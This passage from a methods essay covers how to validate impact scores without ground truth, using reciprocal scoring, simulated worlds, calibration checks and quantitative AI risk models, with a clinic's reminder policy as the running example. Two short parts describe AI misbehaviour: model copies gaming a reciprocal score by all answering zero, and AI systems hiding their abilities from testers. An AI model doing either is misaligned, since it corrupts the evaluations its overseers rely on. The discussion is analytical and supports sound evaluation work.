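| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

All figures are medians. Errors are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better. Both scored groups beat the control group. They did not differ significantly from each other on the best estimate (p = 0.40), but the group scored against outcomes did better across the percentiles (p = 0.03).

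This was an easier setting than the one the method is meant for. The participants were predicting the forecasts of a panel that the instructions described as very accurate, rather than those of a group like their own. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, argues that this gave them a stronger reason to be truthful. The superforecasters' own prizes also depended on real outcomes, which are unavailable for a question that never resolves. The experiment therefore shows that a prize for matching good forecasters can motivate people about as well as a prize for accuracy, but not that two groups predicting only each other would stay close to the truth.

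### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

In the second study, two such teams of experienced forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 predicting US deaths from COVID-19, first as a baseline and then under each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies. Each team's prizes depended on the other team's medians. The table gives the median estimates for six of the policies, with the later evidence that Karger and colleagues cite.

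| Policy | Deaths prevented in 2020 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | Weak support in several studies |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | In Europe, stricter mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | See above |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | Relatively weak evidence of an effect |
| Ban on gatherings over 50 | 7,500 | In Europe, limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures |
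| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | None cited |

The largest estimate was 48,000, for a bundle of the stay-at-home order, the mask mandate and free masks. The two teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, though the 2021 rankings covered only five policies.

The later studies can check the ranking only roughly, because they cover other places and define the policies differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* compares the forecasts with a well-known study of such policies and finds that the two rank them in roughly the same order, except for stay-at-home orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that their stay-at-home order was stricter than most real ones, which might explain the mismatch. *Mantic Monday 11/15* adds that even a perfect match would not be very impressive, since the forecasters could have found the study and reported its results.

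The baseline forecasts are easier to check, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but nearly 379,000 were reported. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the US had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. That was already above the forecasters' median estimate of the 95th percentile for the year, which was 300,000.

The ranking could still be right if the low baseline shrank every estimate by the same proportion, but the clinic also needs accurate magnitudes to weigh prevented illnesses against lost time.

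### Shared errors and private knowledge

Forecasters are rewarded for a mistake if both groups make it. Suppose the clinic's nurses have all read a hospital study in which the probability of a delay after a missed appointment is given as 0.05, when the true figure is 0.02. Both groups estimate that phone calls prevent six illnesses, and the clinic chooses B. The true number is 2.4, so A would have been better.

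Now suppose one nurse has seen the local records and knows the right answer, but expects the other group to say six. In the model above, this nurse's best forecast is

f = (α × 2.4 + π × 6) / (α + π).

If the nurse cares equally about the truth and the prize, she or he forecasts 4.2, which still favours A. If the nurse cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, the forecast rises to 5.1, which favours B. Raising the prize to encourage effort therefore gives well-informed people more reason to hide what they know.

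Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private knowledge rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But that rises to 61% if each person's chance is only 1%, and to 59% if the team is five nurses with a 10% chance each. The person who finds the information also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

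In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose to address shared bias by recruiting people with strong records, who have less reason to expect bias from one another. This makes honest reporting more attractive but doesn't prevent errors that nobody recognises. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in the 2022 existential-risk tournament had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while domain experts had given it 24.6%. Two panels of superforecasters could have matched each other closely on those questions and both been wrong. Karger and his colleagues concede that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions, and that the problem is worse for counterfactual questions about policy.

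There is also direct evidence that the incentives can distort reports. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at 15%. Three gave as their reason information that the other team might not have, and four gave bias they expected in the other team. To limit laziness and collusion, Karger and colleagues recommend anonymous teams, more than two groups and written reasons for each forecast. These precautions are sensible, but they don't correct an honest mistake that all the forecasters make.

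### Other ways to reward honest answers

Several older methods also score people against their peers. The simplest, output agreement, rewards people for giving the same answer. Under peer prediction, the organiser uses a known shared prior to convert each person's report into a probability that a randomly chosen colleague will report the same thing, then applies a proper scoring rule to that probability and the colleague's report. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the prior. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions, and the rest is ln(actual share ÷ geometric average of predicted shares) for the answer given. If 30% of nurses call a delay likely when the average prediction was 20%, that answer scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41. People tend to treat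 their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they should expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is. In theory, this makes it best to answer honestly if everyone else does.

Lehmann reviews more than 25 such methods and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them. In the first experiment on peer prediction, participants learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than people on a fixed fee. Most studies of the truth serum simply told participants that honesty would maximise their reward, without explaining the scoring. This can work well. In one experiment, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real. When it was hypothetical, they claimed they would give 77%, but only 47% if they were told that honesty would maximise their reward. However, people usually know how generous they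 are, whereas the nurses could be honest about treatment delays and still be wrong.

### Evidence on long-run questions

Forecasters who predict their peers well also seem to be more accurate on questions that resolve. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used peer-prediction scores to identify the better forecasters without their track records. Giving those forecasters more influence improved the combined forecasts across 14 datasets. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that scoring forecasters against a crowd's forecast identifies skill almost as well as scoring them against outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include peer-based measures among five kinds of indicator for spotting skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and others in which scoring people against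 a combined forecast improved accuracy on rare events about as much as the Brier score did.

It is still unknown whether forecasters who predict their peers well are also accurate over decades. Karger and colleagues (2022) hypothesize that accuracy will decline more slowly with the forecast horizon under reciprocal scoring, because forecasters get feedback within days. Lehmann describes one attempt to study peer prediction for long-term forecasting, but it asked no long-term questions and its participants did worse than random guessing. The existential-risk tournament found that short-run accuracy, scored against outcomes, was unrelated to views on long-run risk, but that comparison left out skill at predicting peers. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

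### Copies of one AI model

Replacing the nurses with copies of the clinic's own system would save money and avoid communication between forecasters, but the reciprocal score would then mostly measure how repeatable the system is. This is because a copy can predict the other copies' answers by answering the question itself. Suppose two groups of 25 copies give answers that vary around six illnesses with a standard deviation of one. The two groups' medians will usually be within 0.7 of each other, even if the true number is 2.4.

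Keeping the copies apart wouldn't prevent coordination either, because the same model with the same instructions may choose the same easy answer without communicating. If a developer trained the system to maximise its reciprocal score, the copies could get a perfect score by all answering zero to every question.

Using models from different developers helps only if the models make different mistakes, and they may not, since the three frontier models all rated severe attacks too low. It would be better to give the groups different evidence, such as local records for one and published trials for the other. Agreement would then be more informative, though both groups could still misread their evidence in the same way.

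If the clinic's network can randomise, it doesn't have to rely on agreement. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that a forecast will be scored. Forecasters could first predict the number of missed appointments at every clinic, both with and without a switch to phone calls. The network would then draw lots to decide which clinics switch, and score the forecast for the policy each clinic drew. Since forecasters wouldn't know which forecast would count, they would do best to answer both honestly. The draw doesn't depend on how ill a clinic's patients are, so the difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of the policy's effect.

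## Testing the estimator in simulated worlds

Even when a validator assigns policies to clinics by lot, each clinic follows only one. In a simulated world, the validator can run the same clinic with text messages (Option A) and with phone calls (Option B) from the same starting state. The difference between the two runs is the total effect of the choice, including illnesses that appear a year later and lost minutes that no patient would report. The validator gives the estimator only the data it would have in reality, then compares its score with the known effect.

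### Building the world and planting the effects

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) test forecasters using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations compete. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the game continue. Forecasters see only a report on the game at turn 60, then predict its state up to 210 turns later.

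The clinic could proceed as follows:

1. Build a simulated clinic, with patients who differ in health and phone habits, and staff who can make only so many calls.
2. Plant effects of known size, such as a 0.05 probability that a missed appointment delays treatment. Vary the sizes from world to world, and include some worlds in which the two policies do equally well.
3. Copy each world at the decision date and run it under A and under B until the late illnesses have appeared.
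4. Give the estimator only the records that a real clinic would have on the decision date.
5. Have it score both options, then compare its scores with the true ones.

The validator sets the individual steps but has to run the simulation to find the total impact, because effects on one patient spill over to others, for example through busy phone lines.

### How many runs the true effect takes

Chance also affects who falls ill, so one pair of runs does not give the true effect. The variance of a count of rare events is about equal to its mean. If the runs are independent and the expected numbers of illnesses are ten and four, the difference between the two counts has a variance of 14 and a standard deviation of 3.7. A single pair would make A look better about a third of the time. To get a standard error of 0.5 illnesses, or 0.09 points of the score, the validator needs 14 / 0.5² = 56 pairs.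 Lost time is much easier to measure, since the 4,000 additional cases vary by only about 63 from pair to pair, or 0.01 points.

Using the same random numbers in both runs reduces the work, because

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B).

Suppose each simulated patient gets one random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and both runs use the same numbers. A patient misses the appointment under A if the first number is below 0.10, and under B if it is below 0.04. Everyone who falls ill under B also falls ill under A, so the covariance is 4. The variance of the difference drops to 10 + 4 − 8 = 6, and 24 pairs are enough.

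In this simulation, no patient who would have stayed well with a text becomes ill with a phone call. This result follows from how the runs share random numbers, so it is not evidence about h, the number of patients harmed, which even a perfect trial does not determine.

Shared numbers can also become misaligned. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that many simulations draw every random number in sequence from one central generator. If B's run uses an extra number to decide whether a patient picks up the phone, every later patient gets a different number from the one in A's run. The runs may then be almost independent, and the validator needs 56 pairs again. Attaching each number to a particular event, such as "patient 18 decides whether to attend on 12 March", prevents this. According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*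 (2024), matching the numbers properly removes all the unwanted noise that misalignment adds to the difference. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) points out that the validator has to repeat the runs without shared numbers to find out how much sharing has helped.

### Four measures of error

Suppose the validator builds five worlds, and in each one the clinic's system estimates B's lead over A and gives an interval with a stated 90% chance of containing the true lead.

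| World | B's true lead | Estimated lead | Stated interval | Contains the truth? | Loss from following the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.65 to 1.15 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.85 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.65 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.45 | No | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.60 | 0.10 | −0.15 to 0.35 | No | 0.60 |

- **Bias** is the average error, here 0.12 points in B's favour.
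- **Coverage** is the share of intervals that contain the truth, here 40% instead of 90%.
- **Rank correlation** measures whether the estimates put the worlds in the right order. Here it is a perfect 1.
- **Loss** is the additional harm from choosing by the score instead of choosing the better option. It averages 0.14 points.

The perfect rank correlation does not reveal that the system recommends phone calls in all five worlds, including the two where they do more harm. A clinic that always phoned its patients would have the same loss without any estimator, so the validator should also report the loss of such a simple rule. Five worlds are also far too few, because measuring coverage of 90% to within three percentage points takes about 400.

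### Simulation-based calibration

A related method checks an estimator's whole range of uncertainty. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, developed it for Bayesian estimators, which start from a prior distribution, update it with data and return a sample of plausible values. To test the probability of a delay, the clinic would:

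1. draw a true probability from the estimator's own prior;
2. simulate missed appointments and delays with that probability;
3. ask the estimator for 99 plausible values, given the simulated data;
4. count how many of the 99 are below the true probability.

The count, called the rank, is between 0 and 99, and every rank is equally likely if the computation is correct. With 400 repetitions and 20 bins, each bin of the histogram should hold about 20 ranks, and a bin will rarely hold fewer than 10 or more than 32 by chance.

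| Shape of the histogram | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Flat | No error found |
| High in the middle | The estimator's uncertainty is too wide |
| High at both ends | The uncertainty is too narrow, or the sampled values are correlated with one another |
| High on the right | The estimates are too low |
| High on the left | The estimates are too high |

One simulation is not enough to test the program, because a correct program's uncertainty range can miss the true value by chance, and a faulty program whose range is far too wide will nearly always include it.

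Talts and colleagues stress that the method tests only the computation, not the model, because the simulated data are generated from the estimator's assumptions. If the clinic's estimator assumes that only missed appointments delay treatment, the simulated data will include no other delays. The histogram can then be flat even if delays after kept appointments bring the real number of illnesses under A to 28 instead of 10.

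*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds that the test's sensitivity depends on which quantities the validator ranks. The clinic should rank the total score as well as each component, because a system can get the correlation between two components wrong even if its sampled values for each are right. If an AI system has no explicit prior, a sloping histogram may mean only that the validator's prior differs from the one implicit in the system's answers.

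### Synthetic tests of causal estimators

Statisticians have long tested causal methods on simulated data, but often the method's own developer created the data. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) reports a competition in which the organisers created the data and competitors submitted 30 methods, half of them fully automatic. The organisers took 58 characteristics of 4,802 real cases from a study of pregnant women and their children, then simulated who received a treatment and what outcome each person had. They varied features such as how much the effect differed between people, which gave 77 settings and 7,700 datasets.

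Most methods estimated the average effect well, with errors of about 0.05 standard deviations or less, compared with a median effect of 0.68, but their intervals were much worse. One of the best methods, BART, which adds up many small decision trees, gave 95% intervals that contained the true effect only about 82% of the time. A correction brought its coverage close to 95% but made the intervals about 50% longer. Every automatic method also underestimated the effect on average, because most of them pull estimates towards zero and the true effects were mostly positive. An impact score that pulls estimates towards zero would understate the difference between two policies.

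These results apply only where no unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. The organisers guaranteed this and told the competitors so. A clinic can't guarantee it if receptionists choose to phone the patients who sound forgetful, because forgetfulness may also affect the outcome and go unrecorded.

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) reuses the competition to test an AI coding model and argues that the model is unlikely to have seen the solutions, because the competitors' code was never public. But Dorie and colleagues published the code that generates the datasets, so a model could have learned how the data are simulated. A validator who tests an AI estimator should write a new generator and keep it private.

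Some researchers go further and build a simulation from their own data to choose the best estimator for those data. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, tested this approach on the job-training data in which the experimental effect on earnings was $1,794. They applied seven estimators to 1,000 samples and recorded which did best. Then they checked whether two kinds of simulation would have led them to the same one. A placebo simulation labels some untreated people as treated, so the true effect is zero. A structured simulation fits distributions to the data and draws artificial people from them. They compared both with the bootstrap, which resamples the original data, and with choosing an estimator at random.

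| Way of choosing | Absolute bias above the best estimator's | Rank correlation with the true order, bias | Mean squared error above the best estimator's | Rank correlation with the true order, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo simulation | 3,067% | −0.21 | 18% | 0.60 |
| Structured simulation | 3,766% | −0.37 | 16% | 0.64 |
| Bootstrap | 1,000% | 0.02 | 8% | 0.83 |
| Random choice | 1,184% | 0 | 142% | 0 |

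The percentages for bias are so large partly because the best estimator was off by only $16. But both simulations did worse than a random choice, and their rankings tended to reverse the true order. The simulations did much better on mean squared error, which here depended mostly on how much the estimates varied from sample to sample, but the bootstrap did even better. When Advani and colleagues altered the data so that no hidden factor could cause bias, the simulations were still no better than chance at finding the least biased estimator, although the bootstrap lost its advantage.

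A simpler example in the same paper shows how a small omission can cause this. Both simulations assumed that the treatment didn't change how widely outcomes varied. When that was true, the placebo simulation picked the better of two estimators in 97.6% of samples and the structured simulation did so in 100%. When the treatment did change the variation, those rates fell to 1.9% and 3.0%. Advani and colleagues advise researchers to apply several estimators and compare the results.

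### AI estimators in game worlds

AI systems have had little testing of this kind until recently. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, asked eleven language models to predict the effects of edits to 475 Freeciv worlds, such as destroying cities or making a civilisation more aggressive. Since an edit can disturb the shared random numbers, they ran each saved game four times: unedited, unedited again as a check, with the real edit, and with a placebo edit that should change little. They measured the predicted sizes with

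capture = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − true effect|) / (sum of |true effect|).

A perfect prediction has a capture of 1, and a prediction of no effect has a capture of 0. If phone calls prevent six illnesses and an estimator predicts 15, its capture is 1 − 9/6 = −0.5. The table shows five of the models in the main setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol when it also had software tools and a manual of the game's rules.

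| Estimator | Skill at forecasting quantities (extrapolating the trend = 0) | Direction of effect correct | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.08 | 43% | −0.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | 57% | −0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 76% | 0.13 |

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction better than a coin toss, but all eleven would have had smaller errors if they had predicted no effect. Noise in the paired runs limits the best achievable capture to about 0.39, but it can't explain negative scores. The models overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones. Lee and colleagues found that phrasing a question as a conditional hardly changed the accuracy of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the conditional phrasing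 alone probably isn't the cause.

This should concern the clinic, because its choice depends on the size of the effects. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven at forecasting quantities but only slightly better than chance at predicting the direction of effects, so accurate forecasts of missed appointments are weak evidence that a system can estimate the effect of phone calls. The clinic should include placebo decisions in its own test, such as changing the font of the text messages, and check that the system predicts almost no effect.

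Models that did well in CivWorldBench also tended to do well on real-world forecasting leaderboards, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.95. But each comparison covered only four to six models, and the leaderboards score forecasts of what will happen, not predictions of what a decision would change.

### Worlds with simulated people

Strategy games don't include everyday behaviour such as a patient ignoring a phone call, so researchers also build simulated societies in which language models play the people. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) observes that work on simulated online communities has focused much more on whether the behaviour looks plausible than on which causal claims the simulations can justify.

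*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated effects with the findings of classic human studies, using 30 experiments that each change one social factor and keep everything else the same. The best model scored 0.847 on direction when it predicted whether the factor would raise or lower the outcome, but only 0.453 when models acted out the experiment and the researchers measured the result. Longer causal chains were associated with worse results. If the clinic uses a language model as its estimator, a world populated by such models may therefore be a less reliable guide to real patients than the estimator it is supposed to test.

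Simulated people can each behave realistically on their own but produce the wrong effect together. Zheng and colleagues prove this with two people who each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again. The first person repeats the same choice, and in one condition the second person sees it before choosing again. Suppose humans copy the choice they see and simulated people do the opposite. Each person still chooses 1 half the time, in both rounds and both conditions. But showing the choice changes how often the two choices match from 50% to 100% among humans, and from 50% to 0% among simulated people. Similarly, simulated patients could miss appointments at the real rate and still respond to phone calls in the wrong way.

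*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) recommends checking simulated users against real behaviour before running any simulation, and staying within the setting the check covered. It also reports that instructions alone often don't make a model realistic enough, so the model needs further training on real data. For the clinic, the most useful check would be to see whether the simulated patients reproduce the results of past reminder trials.

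*SocietyBench* (2026) uses five real events instead of simulated people, and disguises them so that models can't recall the outcomes. The best of six models scored 75.0, compared with 50 for a trivial forecast. But each event happened only once, so the benchmark can't provide the true effect of a decision.

### When the builder and the estimator share assumptions

The main objection to simulated worlds is that they may contain the same mistakes as the estimator. If both leave out every cause of delayed treatment except missed appointments, the estimator will do very well in a world that is missing most of the illnesses. The risk is greatest when the same AI model writes the simulation and estimates the effects.

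One remedy is to have someone else build the simulated worlds, as in the 2016 competition, whose organisers came from several fields that tend to make different assumptions. At the clinic, nurses and receptionists could describe how reminders go wrong, and a programmer who has never seen the score's formula could turn their accounts into a simulation. The simulation would still miss anything they all overlooked.

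The builder can also add a channel that the estimator wasn't given. For example, it could be the earlier case of busy staff missing calls from sick patients, where two more illnesses under B cut B's lead from 0.28 to −0.08. To make the channel detectable, the builder can include a rise in unanswered calls during an earlier pilot in the estimator's records. The validator then checks whether the estimator detects the rise and whether its interval extends below zero. If it still gives a narrow interval around 0.28, its intervals are too narrow for worlds with unexpected channels, even if its coverage was good in the other worlds.

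A third precaution is to change the structure of the world as well as its numbers. Li and colleagues did this in 250 of their worlds, with different rules, map sizes and teams. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the direction of effects rose from 63% to 69%, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 65% to 59%, which reversed their order. The reversal may be partly chance, because both models were tested on only a tenth of the questions, but it is a good reason to report results for each kind of world separately. All the worlds run on the same game engine, and Li and colleagues say good performance in them does not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

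Changing the simulation's structure can also reveal why an estimator fails. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until an intervention brought them down. Language models saw the first 60 steps as unlabelled numbers and predicted a range of values for later steps. The more capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy, because they raised the top of their range to follow the growth. In a control world with linear growth and the same kind of fall, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.61. The failure therefore depended on accelerating growth as well as the fall.

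Merrill and colleagues then found the same pattern in real data. In 1,339 measles seasons in the US between 1928 and 1962, the correlation was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead. Telling the models that the numbers described a communicable disease removed most of the problem at 20 weeks. The clinic can follow the same order. It can first use simulated worlds to look for conditions in which its system fails, then check its records for those conditions. For example, if the system overreacts to placebo decisions in the simulation, the clinic can ask it to predict the effect of a past font change and compare the prediction with the missed appointments that followed.

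## Deciding what the score may be used for

After these tests, the clinic has to decide what its staff may do with the score. The validator should record the decision in a statement of permitted uses, which lists each use, the evidence for it and the findings that would rule it out. A single verdict of "valid" is too crude, because claims about ranking, size and thresholds fail under different errors.

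*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, makes a similar point about models of AI risk. Enforcing a threshold may require upper-bound estimates, but a lower bound, or just the direction of an effect, may be enough to decide which safeguards to work on first.

| Use | Evidence it needs | Findings that rule it out |
|---|---|---|
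| Ordering the options | Tests under each option of every component that differs between them; the same winner across all defensible weights and severities | An inconsistency larger than the margin; a harm of unknown size under one option only; defensible weights on both sides of the tipping point |
| Estimating size | Calibrated probabilities of the final harm, or a proxy with a known error on past decisions; intervals with good coverage in simulated worlds | An untested late step; a bias that multiplies every harm; leakage in the supporting backtest |
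| Triggering a threshold | To send a policy for review, a credible estimate above the line; to exempt it, a high estimate below the line | A change in the formula since someone set the line; for exemptions, an omitted harm with no upper limit |

A threshold for exempting work from review needs stronger evidence than a threshold for requiring review, because a mistaken exemption can leave a serious harm unexamined, while an unnecessary review wastes a meeting.

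A threshold also needs measurable conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Even a perfectly accurate score could not show when a company had crossed such a threshold.

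### The verdict for the clinic

Suppose the clinic's forecasts of missed appointments are calibrated under both text messages (Option A) and phone calls (Option B), and a survey confirms the figures for lost time. The clinic's records also confirm the delays after kept appointments that the original score left out, so the earlier corrected figures apply. Option A has 28 illnesses and a score of 5.84, and Option B has 23.2 illnesses and a score of 5.78. The illness estimate still depends on a proxy, with the same relative error as in the earlier example.

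| Use | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that phone calls do less harm | B leads by 0.06 points, and wins only if one worsened illness is worse than 833 people losing a few minutes. The doctors' weights imply 900 to 2,400 people, and the patients' weights 400 to 900. | Only with the words "on the doctors' weights" and the chance of error |
| Saying how much harm phone calls avoid | The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.45 to 1.34 points. | No |
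| Sending policies above 2.5 to the review board | Both policies are above 2.5, even at the low end of the illness estimate. | Yes for these two, but the score can't exempt any policy until the board sets a new line |

B leads by 0.41 points at the midpoint of the doctors' range, with a 13% chance that A is better, but A leads by 0.28 points at the midpoint of the patients' range. The clinic can therefore recommend phone calls to people who share the doctors' priorities, but it can't tell patients that the score shows conclusively which option is better.

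The board needs a new line because it chose 2.5 for a score that left out delays after kept appointments. If the score included those delays, even a policy under which nobody missed an appointment would lead to 20 illnesses and score at least 3.60. Every reminder policy would go to the board, so the line would no longer separate more harmful policies from less harmful ones.

### Why passes do not simply add up

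Several passes are strong evidence only if the checks could have failed separately. Suppose there is a 40% chance before testing that the score ranks the policies wrongly, and each check passes a wrong ranking 30% of the time and a right one 90% of the time. After three independent passes, the chance of a wrong ranking is

0.4 × 0.3³ / (0.4 × 0.3³ + 0.6 × 0.9³) = 2.4%.

If the three checks always pass or fail together, they are worth only one pass, and the chance is

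0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 18%.

The validator can find such overlaps by listing what each check relies on and giving the same group number to checks that could share an error. The table shows this for one component, the probability that a missed appointment delays treatment.

| Check | Whose judgement | Data | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses estimate the probability | Clinic nurses | Hospital study | 1 |
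| Two groups of nurses predict each other's estimates | Clinic nurses | Hospital study | 1 |
| Simulated clinic | Clinic nurses, who described how delays happen | Hospital study | 1 |
| Backtest on past policy changes | None | Treatment records | 2 |
| Calibration on this year's delays | None | Treatment records | 2 |
| Interviews with patients who missed appointments | An outside interviewer | Patients' own accounts | 3 |

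The six checks are equivalent to about three independent ones. The checks in group 1 all fail if the hospital study is unrepresentative, and both checks in group 2 fail if the records miss patients treated elsewhere. The validator needs a separate table for each component, because two checks can share an error on one component but not on another.

Two checks with different entries in the table may still not be independent, so the validator should also look for a single mistake that would let both pass. The validator can also test independence by planting an error, such as changing 0.05 to 0.10 in a copy of the hospital study and giving it to nurses who haven't seen the original. The new figure will probably pass the checks in group 1 but should fail the backtest.

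### How quantitative models of AI risk work

Models of AI risk also combine probabilities with severities, but the harms are larger and there are fewer records. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with a scenario, such as criminals using AI in ransomware attacks on small businesses, and calculate

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

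The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Experts estimate how the parts of this formula would change as AI systems improve. Each level of ability is defined by the hardest benchmark task a system can reliably solve. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. A simulation then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of total harm. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, so if an expert is pessimistic about every part, the total reflects that.

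*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks instead, in which the probability of each variable's possible states depends on the variables that influence it. In its phishing example, the quality of AI-written emails and the strength of email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. If, for instance, employees open 30% of well-written messages and 10% of clumsy ones, and half of all messages are well written, the network gives a 20% chance that an employee opens a message. If new evidence raises the share of well-written messages to 80%, that chance rises to 26%. The final variable can be a level of risk, such as "high" or "intolerable", so severity is included in the definition of each level.

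### What their authors have validated

Murray, Barrett and their colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three, and the researchers conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. But a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time, so the test is weak evidence that reviewers catch most errors.

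*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. For the ransomware scenario, the researchers compared the estimates of nine human experts, out of 43 approached, with those of a language model that simulated five experts. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. A validator who compared only the probabilities would have missed this disagreement, and nobody knows which total is closer to the truth.

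The language model also broke a consistency rule by sometimes predicting less additional risk from an AI system that could solve harder tasks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the risk models indicate that AI systems of late 2025 raised expected harm. But the researchers present their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which in effect rules out claims about the size of the increase.

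In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between two methods can't show that both are right. They also acknowledge that they don't model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers, and that for simplicity they give routes to success outside the model a probability of zero. Testers may also fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system may hide its abilities. All the risk models that use those test results would then produce estimates that are too low, so adding more scenarios would not correct the error.

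*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes that future research adapt seven validity tests for Bayesian networks. One checks whether the network leaves out important variables, and another checks whether it would have predicted known attacks from earlier data. The paper says that asking experts whether they broadly agree with a network is not enough. It also says that objective datasets for intolerable risks don't exist yet, and that there is no standard way to turn AI evaluation results into probabilities.

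### What the 2026 workshop proposed

When there are no outcomes to test against, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests measuring a risk model's internal quality through sensitivity analysis and Shapley values. Shapley values divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change.

In the earlier example where three small changes turned B's 0.28-point lead into a 0.25-point lead for A, the health weight accounts for 0.21 points of the shift, and the severity of illness and the number of illnesses prevented account for 0.16 points each. If the clinic repeats the calculation with another panel's estimates and the health weight still accounts for the largest share, the explanation is stable. It can still be wrong, though, because both calculations use the same formula.

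The paper also recommends partial validation, which tests one part of a model against an experiment. In an uplift trial, for instance, researchers measure how much better novices perform a hacking task with access to an AI system. They can compare the result with the risk model's estimate for that step before adding the trial data to the model. Murray, Barrett and their colleagues hope to register predictions for such trials in advance. At the clinic, a trial of reminders would test the estimate for missed appointments in the same way.

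A third proposal is to run several models with different assumptions and compare the results. At the clinic, B leads by 0.28 points in the original model. Its lead falls to 0.06 when the model includes delays after kept appointments, and A leads by 0.30 when the model also includes the two illnesses from unanswered calls. Since including those illnesses changes which option leads, the next thing to measure is probably how many incoming calls go unanswered.

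According to Jackson and colleagues, confidence in an estimate should rise when models built on different assumptions agree. But agreement is not evidence for the assumptions the models share. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, so agreement among them doesn't show that the inputs are independent. Estimating the correlations is hard because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs.

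Finally, the paper recommends that modellers record every assumption, the evidence for it, and their confidence in it, so that they know what to revisit when new information arrives.

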